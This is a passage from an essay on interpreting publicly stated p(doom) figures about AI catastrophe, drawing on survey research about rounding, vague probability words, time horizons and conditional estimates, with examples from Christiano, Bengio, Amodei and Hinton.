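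P(doom) figures are about as round as other people's answers to other questions. Workers know a lot about their own jobs and still round their answers about them, so a round number alone is weak evidence that the speaker has no real opinion.

### When 50 percent means "no idea"

Some round answers don't express a probability. Surveys that asked people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, repeatedly produced too many answers of exactly 50. In two studies, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999, *Fifty-fifty=50%?*) found this excess when people had to supply a number themselves, but not when they could choose from a scale with the options written out. They concluded that some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense that they have no idea.

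Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked people what they had meant by their answers. Their 1,020 respondents judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. People who answered 50 were more likely to say they didn't know than people who gave other numbers. Answers from people who said they didn't know were also worse measurements, because they were less closely related to the respondent's age, illnesses and visits to specialists.

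This explains little of the p(doom) list directly, since only three people on it give 50 percent as their single figure. One of them, Paul Christiano, has published separate, lower figures for narrower outcomes, which someone with no idea would be unlikely to do. But people could also use another number to express having no idea. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe serious but has no idea how likely it is might find 50 too alarming and 1 too dismissive, and settle on 10. One could test this by putting Bruine de Bruin and Carman's follow-up question to people who say 10 percent.

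Speaking to a live interviewer may also encourage rounding. *Video in Survey Interviews* compares people who answered numerical questions in a live video call, in response to recorded video of an interviewer, or in an ordinary web survey. None of the questions was about probability. More people rounded at least once in the live calls than in the web survey, and rounding was more common in the live calls for six of the seven questions. The people who answered recorded video rounded least. Guests on a podcast or a stage also answer a live interviewer, so one would expect them to give rounder figures than people filling in a form.

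### Working out how much a person rounds

A single answer of 30 percent doesn't reveal whether the speaker rounds to the nearest 10 or means exactly 30. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed looking at the same person's other answers. If she answers twenty questions using only 0, 50 and 100, her 50 could mean almost anything in the middle of the scale. If she answers 35 to another question, she can probably tell 30 from 35, so we should read her 30 more narrowly.

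Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari extended this method to seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study, from 2002 to 2014, which gave them about 107 answers per person on health, personal finances and the economy. In each wave, between 43 and 51 percent of respondents used multiples of 5 but nothing finer. Another 26 to 34 percent used nothing finer than multiples of 10. Only 2 to 4 percent ever gave a non-round number between 6 and 94. About four in five people rounded to the same or a neighbouring degree from one wave to the next. Better-educated people and those with higher cognitive scores rounded less.

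About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so the method treats the ends and the middle separately. Suppose someone answers four questions about her finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85 percent. Her answers near the ends (below 25 or above 75) are multiples of 5, and her answers in the middle are multiples of 10. The method therefore replaces 5 with the interval from 2.5 to 7.5, 85 with 82.5 to 87.5, 30 with 25 to 35, and 60 with 55 to 65. It makes no assumption about where in each interval her belief lies.

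The method usually classes a person as rounding to a given precision only if she has given two answers that precise. This caution makes sense because an interval that is too narrow may leave out her belief, while one that is too wide still contains it. Turning every answer into an interval from 0 to 100 would remove that risk, but it would also discard all the information in the answers.

The pattern of someone's answers still doesn't show why she rounds. Manski and Molinari suggest that she may have a precise probability in mind and round it to make it easier to say, or she may have only a rough idea and use the round number to convey that. In the first case, the range of probabilities her answer could stand for reflects her listeners' uncertainty about her belief. In the second, that range comes closer to describing the belief itself, which is an imprecise credence.

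In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari asked older Americans about their chances of developing dementia and needing long-term care. Nearly half had a range in mind rather than a precise probability, and were asked to state it. Dementia is a familiar disease with decades of statistics behind it, so one would expect at least as large a share of people to have a range for an AI catastrophe. The p(doom) list gives a range for 14 of its 39 people, though some may not have stated it themselves.

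Economists also use rounding to measure uncertainty across a population. Carola Binder, who studies consumers' inflation forecasts, assumes that very uncertain people answer in multiples of 5, while more confident people give answers like 2 or 3 percent. She estimates how uncertain the public is from the mix of answers. This works because both kinds of answer are common in inflation surveys. Nearly everyone on the p(doom) list rounds, so her method can't separate the confident speakers from the uncertain ones.

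### The AI figures as intervals

Manski and Molinari's method needs a person's answers to many questions, but most speakers on AI have publicly answered only one. Hinton has given several figures (one in ten, 10 to 20 percent, and more than 50 percent), all multiples of 10. If he rounds to the nearest 10, his "10 to 20 percent" could cover anything from 5 to 25 percent. The top of that wider range is five times the bottom, rather than twice.

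Amodei's 25 percent is harder to interpret because 25 is both a multiple of 5 and a quarter of 100. If he rounds to the nearest 5 percent, it covers 22.5 to 27.5 percent. If he means "about one in four" and rounds to the nearest quarter, it covers 12.5 to 37.5 percent.

People seem to think in quarters. On the depression question, 8.3 percent of responses were 25 or 75, twice the share for 5, 15, 85 and 95 combined. If people who round to fives use 25 and 75 about as often as each of those four numbers, they would account for only a quarter of the 25s and 75s, and the rest would come from people rounding to quarters. This calculation is rough, and it may not apply to Amodei. Well-educated people round less, and he had earlier said "maybe 10% or 20%", which someone who thinks only in quarters would not say.

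Whether his two answers show a change of mind depends on how he was rounding. A credence of 18 percent fits the "maybe 10% or 20%" he gave in 2023, and it also rounds to the 25 percent he gave in 2025 if he was thinking in quarters. If he was rounding to the nearest five, 18 would have become 20, so his 25 would imply a credence higher than 18 percent.

| Stated figure | If the speaker rounds to | It covers |
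|---|---|---|
| 50% | tens | 45 to 55% |
| 25% | quarters | 12.5 to 37.5% |
| 25% | fives | 22.5 to 27.5% |
| 10 to 20% | tens | 5 to 25% |
| 10% | tens | 5 to 15% |
| 10% | fives | 7.5 to 12.5% |
| 5% | fives | 2.5 to 7.5% |
| 1% | whole percentages | 0.5 to 1.5% |
| 1% | whole percentages, but never says less than 1 | 0 to 1.5% |

Some of these intervals overlap, so a list may not rank people in the order of their beliefs. The philosopher Toby Ord says 10 percent and Amodei says 25, yet both could have a credence of 14. But ordinary rounding can't explain the large disagreements, such as the one between Ord's 10 percent and Yudkowsky's "more than 95".

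### Small numbers

Rounding by the same number of points distorts a small probability much more than a middling one. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten and says 50 might mean 45 or 55, and the higher risk is only about a fifth greater than the lower. If they say 10, they might mean 5 or 15, and the higher risk is three times the lower.

The logarithmic scoring rule also penalizes a 5-point error more when the probability is near zero. If a forecaster's well-founded probability is 45 percent and she reports 50, the expected penalty is about 0.005. If her probability is 2 percent and she reports 7, it is about 0.026, five times as much. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the squared difference in points.

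The problem is worse at 1 percent, because that may be the smallest number many people ever say. In conversation, "0.01 percent" sounds fussy and "zero" sounds dogmatic. Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment includes a forecaster who never goes below 1 percent. Similarly, a guest who thinks the chance is far smaller may still say "maybe 1 percent" to be polite, which is also what someone who really means 1 percent would say.

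People can express very small probabilities when the setting invites it, as the superforecasters did in the persuasion tournament with their 0.38 percent. LeCun's entry on the p(doom) list is below 0.01 percent, and he remarks that an asteroid is more likely to wipe humanity out. Both fit the finding that people are more exact near the ends of the scale. But nobody on the list uses a number between 1 and 5 percent, although the median among the tournament's specialists was about 3 percent, so anyone on the list with a credence of 2 or 3 percent has rounded it or given a range around it.

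The same thing happens near 100 percent. Yampolskiy's range of 99.9 to 99.999999 percent looks extremely narrow, but it implies that humanity's chance of survival is anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million.

### Can anyone use finer numbers?

If the digits beyond the first carried no information, rounding forecasts would not make them less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts about world politics from the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments that ran from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 people, each of whom had made at least 25 predictions in a tournament year. They covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date.

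The researchers made the forecasts coarser and measured how much accuracy they lost. They based the coarser scales on how intelligence analysts express probability. Phrases like "we judge" divide probabilities into two groups, levels of confidence divide them into three, and the official lists of probability words divide them into seven. With seven equal groups, forecasts of 62 and 68 percent become the same. Coarsening consistently made the forecasts less accurate, whichever scoring rule the researchers used, and the loss wasn't limited to extreme probabilities or to events in the near future.

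Forecasters' ability to make such distinctions depended little on education or numerical skill. But Barbara Mellers, a co-author of the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in forecasts of mass atrocities, that coarse scales lose information about the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters in particular. Friedman added that precision helped especially with very rare events, which is consistent with the arithmetic for small probabilities.

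These results count against the common complaint that any exact-looking probability for a complicated political event is false precision. They help less in deciding whether Buterin's 12 percent is better than 10. The researchers could measure how much the extra digits improved accuracy because the tournament's questions had resolved, and there is no such check for human extinction. Also, someone who rounds to tens has eleven values to choose from, so most p(doom) figures are already finer than the seven-step scale on which the forecasters lost accuracy.

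A rounded percentage can still report a credence. A hiker who says that the next hut is two hours away has a belief about how far it is, even if she would have said the same of a hut 1 hour 50 minutes away. She will be surprised to arrive after half an hour and worried if she is still walking after four. Similarly, if Ord would be unwilling to accept 1 percent or 50 percent, his 10 percent reports a credence to one significant figure. To show that a speaker has no credence, a critic would need evidence that the speaker would have been just as happy with a very different number.

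An unround number is no better evidence of a considered belief than a round one. One forum writer arrived at a p(doom) of 2.76 percent after a live debate with Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates. Shapira had listed eleven claims, such as that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence or that an unaligned superintelligence would spare humanity, and argued that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one. The writer estimated the probability that each of most of these claims was true, then multiplied the chances that they were false.

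Nearly all the inputs were round numbers. The writer put the chance that human-level AI won't arrive by 2040 at 15 percent, the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness at 30 percent, and the chance that the most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe at 50 percent. The writer gave an 80 percent chance that people will live in peace once they have solved the problem of aligning superintelligence, and admitted that this figure was based only on "vibes". If it had been 70 percent, the chance of things going wrong at that step would have been 30 percent instead of 20, and the final answer would have risen by half, to about 4.1 percent.

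The decimals in 2.76 percent came from multiplying guesses, and they are no more reliable than those guesses. But the figure is easier to criticize than a bare "about 3 percent" would have been, because the writer showed every step and a reader can see which guess to dispute.

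## Which outcome is meant, by when, and on what condition?

Listeners may be unsure what a figure is the probability of, even if the speaker gives it to two decimal places. One researcher may think there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead by 2036, another a 10 percent chance that people will some day lose control of AI, and a third a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence. All three would answer "10 percent" when an interviewer asks for their p(doom), though each might disagree with the other two estimates.

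### What counts as doom

Paul Christiano gave a few probabilities on a podcast in 2023 and saw some people misinterpret them. He then published separate probabilities for the different things people might mean by doom. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
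| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as more destructive wars | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

He counts AI as powerful once it makes human labor obsolete, and by "most humans" he means more than half. The 46 percent includes 22 percent for takeover and 9 percent for mass death without a takeover, which leaves 15 percentage points for other ways of ruining the future. So he could truthfully give 20, 22 or 46 percent as his p(doom) on the same day, depending on which outcome he took the question to mean.

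Christiano distinguishes AI takeover from mass death because he thinks an AI that had seized control might still care about humans a little, enough to let them live. One reader put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80 to 90 percent and had assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20 than to 50. After seeing Christiano's breakdown, the reader wrote that they disagreed less than it had seemed.

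Christiano asks people to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and says he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. That variation is about as large as the differences in the table. But while a change of mood can move an answer up or down, the 46 percent can never be smaller than the 22 percent, because the outcome it refers to includes the other one.

Some people also restrict p(doom) to certain causes. One forum essayist puts his at 2.6 percent, counting only the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He gives about an 8 percent chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Quoting only the 2.6 percent would therefore leave out about three-quarters of the risk he sees of AI ruining humanity.

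Two people can be about 48 points apart on a list of p(doom) figures and still nearly agree about extinction by 2050. Vitalik Buterin, whose p(doom) is about 12 percent, puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more. A commenter on Christiano's post puts doom at 60 percent but extinction by 2050 at 10 percent.

### "Really, really badly"

In September 2025, Dario Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", without using the word "doom". The risks he listed, according to Axios, included models acting autonomously, threats to national security and job losses. Job losses can be severe without anyone dying, so his phrase may cover much more than extinction.

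The press mostly narrowed the outcome. Axios described the number he was asked for as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". An Axios column three months earlier had defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and had listed his 10 to 25 percent under that definition. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean a mixture of threats to societal systems, existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes. Windows Central linked the 25 percent to job losses in its headline and to "AI dooming us all" in its text.

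Axios has a reasonable defence, because Jim VandeHei had asked for a p(doom) and people normally answer the question they heard unless they say otherwise. But Amodei objected to the term and used his own words, which suggests that he didn't accept the question as it stood. If he did mean something broader, his probability of extinction is below 25 percent by an unknown amount. If he divided up bad outcomes in the same proportions as Christiano, he would put the chance that most people die at 25 × 20/46, or about 11 percent, but there is no particular reason to think that he does.

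Very similar words can refer to a much worse outcome. In Capital Brief's *'Everyone dies, or worse'*, the Australian entrepreneur Hunter Jay gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that things "go quite badly", which he explains as "meaning everyone dies — or worse". Without that explanation, a reader would probably have thought him less worried than Amodei, because "quite badly" sounds milder than "really, really badly".

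### By when

Evan Hubinger specified a ten-year period for his figure, while Amodei specified none. In December 2024, newspapers reported Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as the risk over the next thirty years, but Hinton later accepted an interviewer's suggestion of twenty years.

The period matters a great deal if the danger continues. If it is the same every year and comes to 10 percent over a decade, the risk over n decades is

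1 − 0.9^n

A constant risk of 10 percent per decade adds up to 27 percent over thirty years and 65 percent over a hundred. A risk of 10 percent over a century, spread evenly, is about 1 percent per decade. So if two people both say "10 percent", but one means the next ten years and the other means the next hundred, their estimates for the next ten years differ by a factor of about ten.

Some people set no time limit. Isaac King, who has argued on LessWrong that people should stop using the term p(doom), notes that Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI ever kills everyone. If the yearly risk stayed constant, however small, that chance would be 100 percent. Fridman's figure is about 10 percent, so if King has understood him correctly, Fridman must expect the yearly risk to fall.

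A constant yearly risk is a poor description of what most of these speakers fear. Hubinger worries mainly about systems that nobody has built yet, so on his view the yearly risk should start near zero and rise, and it may later fall again. Christiano puts almost all the probability of a takeover in the first ten years after powerful AI arrives, so a world that got through those years would be fairly safe from one.

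The yearly risk can also fall in a person's estimate because she doesn't know how dangerous AI is. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that AI is harmless and that it carries a 20 percent risk every decade. Her estimate of the risk for the coming decade is then 10 percent. If everyone is still alive at the end of it, she should raise her probability that AI is harmless from 50 to about 56 percent, and raise it further after each additional decade of survival.

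| What the speaker believes | Risk within 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is the same every year | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| AI is either harmless or carries a 20% risk per decade, with even odds | 10% | 24% | 45% |
| The danger ends after the first decade | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Nobody can convert a ten-year figure into a hundred-year one without knowing what the speaker expects to happen over the other ninety years. Careful forecasters don't seem to assume a constant risk. The LEAP experts' medians for rapid AI progress imply that the yearly risk roughly halves after 2050.

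Even an explicit date can be attached to the wrong event. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* says in its headline that extinction could come within a decade, but its text reports Yoshua Bengio's view as being that machines could pose an existential *threat* in that time. A threat that begins in 2035 might not do its damage until 2050, if it ever does.

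Christiano's ten years begin when somebody builds powerful AI. If that happens in 2045, his period runs until 2055, well after Hubinger's has ended. To compare their figures, a reader would also need to know when Christiano expects powerful AI and how confident he is that it will come at all.

### On what condition

A probability can depend on something else happening first. If P(doom | AI) is the probability of doom given that somebody builds advanced AI, and doom without such AI is too unlikely to matter, then

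P(doom) = P(AI) × P(doom | AI)

Someone may think advanced AI has a 50 percent chance of being built in the period she has in mind, and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is built. Her overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. She can honestly answer 20 percent or 10 percent. If she gives the first number and a colleague with the same views gives the second, an interviewer who doesn't ask whether the numbers are conditional may report that she is twice as worried as he is.

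People with opposite opinions about whether advanced AI will be built, and how dangerous it would be, can also give nearly equal overall figures. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance that it will be built, and an 80 percent chance that it would then be fatal, arrives at 4 percent. Another who sees a 90 percent chance that it will be built, but trusts people to handle it and puts the risk at 5 percent, arrives at 4.5 percent.

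The public list of p(doom) figures mixes conditional and unconditional estimates. It gives 50 percent for Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, but this is the risk if someone creates superintelligence, a condition that appears only in a footnote. According to another footnote, an entry of under 1 percent already takes human intervention into account.

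Estimates can also be conditional on what people do about the danger. Christiano's 22 percent for a takeover assumes that people will make realistic efforts to avoid one. He wrote under his post that he would perhaps say 50 percent if there were no policy effort whatsoever, but he added that "no policy effort" was hard to define and that this was a serious ambiguity. The "coin flip" in his 2026 lectures assumed that companies build AI as fast as they can. It matches what he said three years earlier about a world that makes no effort, so the difference between it and 22 percent doesn't show that he has become more worried, though he may well have.

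If a speaker leaves out this condition, listeners can take a figure to mean the opposite of what the speaker believes. One LessWrong writer has met people whose p(doom) is low because they think charging ahead would be so obviously dangerous that humanity is bound to slow down. A listener who hears only the low number may conclude there is no need to slow down.

### How Bengio got to 20 percent

Bengio based his 20 percent estimate on a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50 percent chance of an attack on humanity by AI or its users. The product of those two steps is more than 25 percent, so the estimate must involve something else, likely an assumption about regulation. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio invited experts to answer a poll on the probabilities of four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its regulations.

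- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect humanity from catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

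P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. If P(A) is 0.5 and B and C each have a probability of 0.3, the bracket comes to 0.51, which fits Bengio's "more than 50 percent", and the product so far is 25.5 percent. If existing defences have a one in five chance of holding, the product falls to 20.4 percent. The 0.3s and the one in five are invented, but they show how a modest allowance for defences would close the gap.

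The formula treats B and C as independent. If malicious and careless instructions tend to occur in the same circumstances, the bracketed term is smaller. If they always occur together, it falls to 0.3 and the risk falls to 12 percent.

If Bengio reached his 20 percent in roughly this way, it isn't the probability of human extinction within ten years. The deadline applies only to A, so the catastrophe could come later. Bengio also counts severe harm to human rights and democracy as catastrophic. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview from the same year, he prefers the term "loss of control" to "existential risk", because people could lose control to an AI that doesn't destroy them. He also says it is "hard to be quantitative about these things".

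The assumption about regulation matters even more. Bengio estimates that cutting the number of people with access to such AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much, from 20 percent to about 0.02 percent. Someone who accepted his numbers and thought there was an even chance of such strict restrictions would put the overall probability at about 10 percent. Yet If Anyone Builds It includes him in a collection of scientists' comments that explains p(doom) as the probability of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes", without mentioning what governments do.

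### What people hear in "30 percent"

Listeners can misunderstand what a percentage refers to even when the event is familiar and the speaker has defined it. The US National Weather Service defines the chance of rain as the likelihood that a measurable amount will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast means. They could choose among rain in 30 percent of the region, rain for 30 percent of the time, and rain on 30 percent of days like tomorrow.

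Only the last of these is right, because the others imply that it will certainly rain somewhere or for a while. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. In those four cities, the most popular answer was that it would rain 30 percent of the time, and more people picked the correct answer as the *least* appropriate than picked either of the others. A few people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. People who had lived longer with such forecasts did only slightly better.

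The result may depend partly on the options people are given. In a smaller American study from 1980, which used longer and more explicit wording, only 3 percent of 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, chose the share of time, and another 3 percent chose the share of the area. Most respondents took the forecast to mean rain somewhere in the area, when it refers to rain at any one particular place. The researchers concluded that people understand the probability but misunderstand which event it refers to.

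Gigerenzer and colleagues think the event is only part of the trouble and recommend that forecasters name the class of cases they have in mind, for example by adding that it rains on three out of ten occasions when they make this prediction. Nobody can add such a sentence to a doom figure, since there is no collection of similar worlds to count. The weather researchers Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler had a reading that fits better. For them, a 30 percent forecast means that the forecaster would be equally happy with $3 for certain or $10 if it rains, and it concerns tomorrow alone. That requires no class of similar days, only an agreed definition of rain. (Money works less well as a measure when the event is the end of the world, but the need for a definition is the same.)

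Misreading the forecast made little difference to when people said they would take an umbrella. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked their respondents how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took one on an hour's errand. Those who understood the forecast correctly said 56 percent on average, those who thought the percentage referred to time said 54, and those who thought it referred to the region said 51.

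These findings concern listeners. The weather service had decided what would count as rain before it issued any probabilities, so the public's confusion is no evidence that forecasters lack a credence. But someone who gives a p(doom) may never have decided what would count as doom, and in that case it is also unclear whether the speaker has a credence.

### Can a credence be about something vague?

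King argues against the term "doom" because its possible meanings could have wildly different probabilities, and people who don't specify theirs end up talking past each other. He doesn't go as far as denying that a figure for an undefined "doom" is a credence, though it might seem not to be one if a credence needs a definite proposition. He doesn't object to probabilities themselves, and complains about critics who dismiss them as made up. He wants people to say exactly which class of future events they mean when talking to those who understand probability, and with everyone else he would drop the numbers and say that AI is risky.

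A comment under King's post shows how bad the confusion can get. Alice and Bob both think AI will very likely disempower humanity, and neither is especially worried that it will kill everyone. Alice says her p(doom) is 90 percent, meaning disempowerment. Bob, who thinks she means killing everyone, is astonished and says his is 5 percent. He puts disempowerment at 95 percent but thinks the benefits of AI would make it acceptable. They now believe they disagree about what will happen, although they agree, and they haven't noticed that they disagree about whether disempowerment would be acceptable.

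Liron Shapira, who asks his guests on Doom Debates for their p(doom), defended the practice in reply to a later post that criticised the term on similar grounds. He concedes that arguing over 30 or 70 percent would be a waste of time if everyone's answer lay between 10 and 90. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90 percent and the policy analyst Dean Ball less than 0.1 percent, and Shapira thinks this difference explained most of their disagreement about policy. He claims only that the question yields "about 1 bit" of useful information, as much as one yes-or-no answer. Another commenter added that two people may mean different things by 50 percent, but it is "still an alarming number that means something" and is no vaguer than saying one is worried about AI.

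The post's writer replied that he objected to vague statements only when people don't notice the vagueness, and a percentage makes it easy to overlook.

Shapira's argument works as long as changing the definition doesn't move the answer past one of his limits. Christiano's 20, 22 and 46 percent all lie between 10 and 90, so Shapira would learn the same thing from any of them. But Bob's answer goes from 5 to 95 percent depending on the definition. The post's writer has also met people who think AI might kill 99.999 percent of humanity but would keep a few thousand alive for science, and who therefore put their p(doom) at about zero. Shapira would class them with the optimists. Changing the period can also move a small figure past a limit, since a constant risk of 5 percent per decade comes to 40 percent over a century.

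Neither King nor Shapira quite answers the question about the speaker's own state of mind. People do have degrees of belief in vague propositions. A farmer can be 70 percent confident that the winter will be hard without having decided how many nights of frost make a hard winter. A mild one would surprise her, and she buys more hay. She might not know what to call a borderline winter, but if she considers such winters unlikely, they hardly affect her number.

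By the same reasoning, "doom" can be fairly vague. Suppose a speaker hasn't decided whether it would count as extinction if ten thousand people survived in bunkers. If she gives that outcome half a percent, her indecision can shift her figure by at most half a point, and she still has a credence. Now suppose she hasn't decided whether to count a takeover that leaves most people alive, and gives that 11 percent, roughly what Christiano's figures imply. Her p(doom) could be 11 or 22 percent, depending on whether she counts it. "Doom" is then ambiguous between two outcomes rather than slightly vague, and she has a separate credence in each.

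Philosophers who study vagueness often treat a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. By that standard, Christiano could say that the probability of doom is between 15 and 50 percent, since this holds for all three of his main outcomes, but he couldn't truthfully give a single number. This range looks like an imprecise credence, but choosing a definition of doom would narrow it at once, while new evidence about AI might not.

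King tolerates almost no vagueness when people compare probabilities, because even a factor-of-two difference can start a pointless argument. Shapira tolerates any amount that doesn't move a guest's estimate across 10 or 90 percent. A speaker can be vaguer than King would like and still have a credence, if she thinks the borderline cases are unlikely or is willing to give a range. Amodei's 25 percent could meet that condition, and an interviewer could learn a lot by asking him whether it includes a future in which everyone is alive but most people have lost their jobs.

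## Are spoken percentages used like words such as "likely" or "a real risk"?

Someone who has said exactly what she means by doom, and by what date, may still be using the number loosely. She could mean "10 percent" as a statement of how confident she is, or as another way of saying "a real risk". People who study likelihood words have found them very vague and mostly recommend using numbers instead, but they mean numbers that a forecaster chooses with some care. A number that a podcast guest gives offhand may be as vague as the word it replaces.

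### A serious possibility and a fair chance

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked what odds they had in mind. Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said his own odds were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board responsible for the estimate what odds each of them had meant. They had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed, but their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

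Kent drew up a chart that matched five phrases to ranges of odds. "Probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "almost certainly not" meant 7 percent, give or take about 5. He had first tried eleven phrases, but decided the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought even five gave language a bogus precision, and he eventually gave up trying to make everyone use them.

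In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark tested how widespread such disagreements were. He had 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers choose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. He counted the answers as a consensus only if at least 70 percent of them fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" met that standard, with 90 percent of analysts within 10 points of 75. "Serious possibility" did not, because only 49 percent of analysts were within 10 points of the most common answer, and the answers ranged from about 25 to 95. Only one of the 303 people thought that none of the expressions had a numerical equivalent, so the rest did think of the words as amounts, though they often disagreed about which amounts.

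People who know the official meaning of a probability word don't necessarily use it. *Perception of Probability Words* describes a later survey of NATO officers who knew Kent's scale but clearly weren't using it.

In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They called the supply arrangements "marginal at best" and noted that the troops had no amphibious training, but still concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". General David Gray, whose committee had studied the plan for the Chiefs, later said the committee had expected people to understand "a fair chance" as "not too good". According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom 1998), the new Kennedy administration took the report as an endorsement.

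Gray had good reason to remember being cautious, because the invasion had failed by then. But Bates and Rosenbloom also report that his committee had been somewhat pessimistic. According to the same account, the Chiefs toned this down because they thought it rude to criticise another agency's operation uninvited, so the phrase was polite as well as vague.

The planners also had a numerical estimate, but it didn't help them. Officers who inspected the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and reported that the invasion would fail without surprise. Taken literally, this meant the invasion had at most a 15 percent chance of success. The Chiefs still told the president that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

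### Measuring the vagueness

The same person will accept several numbers for one word, so asking for a single number hides part of the problem. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, therefore described a word's meaning by a membership function, which scores every probability from 0, if the word doesn't apply at all, to 1, if it applies fully. For one person, "likely" might score 0 at 40 percent, 0.5 at 60 and 1 at 75, then fall to 0.6 at 95, where she would rather say "almost certain". The researchers estimated these functions from people's comparisons between pairs.

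The curves' peaks and widths differ from person to person. Each person's own use of a word also varies, but considerably less than usage differs between people. In one of Budescu's experiments, 20 people came up with 111 different phrases for 11 probabilities.

Budescu later studied the reports of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate change, in which "very likely" means a chance of more than 90 percent. His participants read eight sentences from the reports and put numbers on the likelihood words. Some had a link to a table of the official meanings, which they opened only one time in eight, and their numbers agreed with the table 27 percent of the time. Others saw the official range in brackets after each word, and their numbers agreed with it 40 percent of the time. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* points out that readers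 also took high probabilities to be lower than the scientists meant and low ones to be higher.

The poor agreement may be partly because the IPCC's ranges overlap, with "likely" covering everything above 66 percent, including "very likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, repeated the experiment with 924 people and statements from American intelligence reports, which use words with official ranges that don't overlap. Participants gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the writers could have meant. On average, these ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32 percent when people saw only the words, and by 66 percent when they also saw the numbers in brackets.

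A reader who fully understands a term could still score well below 100 percent on that measure. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent, and a reader who answers 10 to 15 scores only 33 percent, although her answer falls entirely within that range.

The newest large replication of Kent's exercise is an online quiz by Adam Kucharski. More than 5,000 people took it, according to Thimons (2026) in *Tidy Tuesday*. They put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 19 phrases and judged which phrase in a pair conveyed the higher probability. Each person saw ten pairs, with one repeated to check consistency. Kucharski explains in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that one of the phrases, "realistic possibility", officially means a 40 to 50 percent chance in British intelligence. More than half of the numbers people gave were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in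 5, so people were translating one rough expression into another. They had also volunteered for a quiz about words, so they may have thought about words more than most people do.

The severity of an event can also change what a word means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that ten of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less. One of them considered triggering an avalanche "likely" if 8 slopes in 100 would give way. The researchers suggest that some forecasters may regard even 10 percent as high when the event is an avalanche. People who work on human extinction could easily come to regard small probabilities of it as high too.

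Philip Tetlock objects to vague words because they make forecasters hard to hold accountable. Harford illustrates this with an invented forecast that Ruritania's economy "may soon be facing a currency crisis". Nobody can prove the forecaster wrong, because he hasn't said what counts as a crisis or when he expects it. Tetlock's remedy is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. A percentage then lets others score the forecaster over many such questions. An offhand p(doom) often includes a percentage but no measurable outcome or deadline.

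### What people hear in a number

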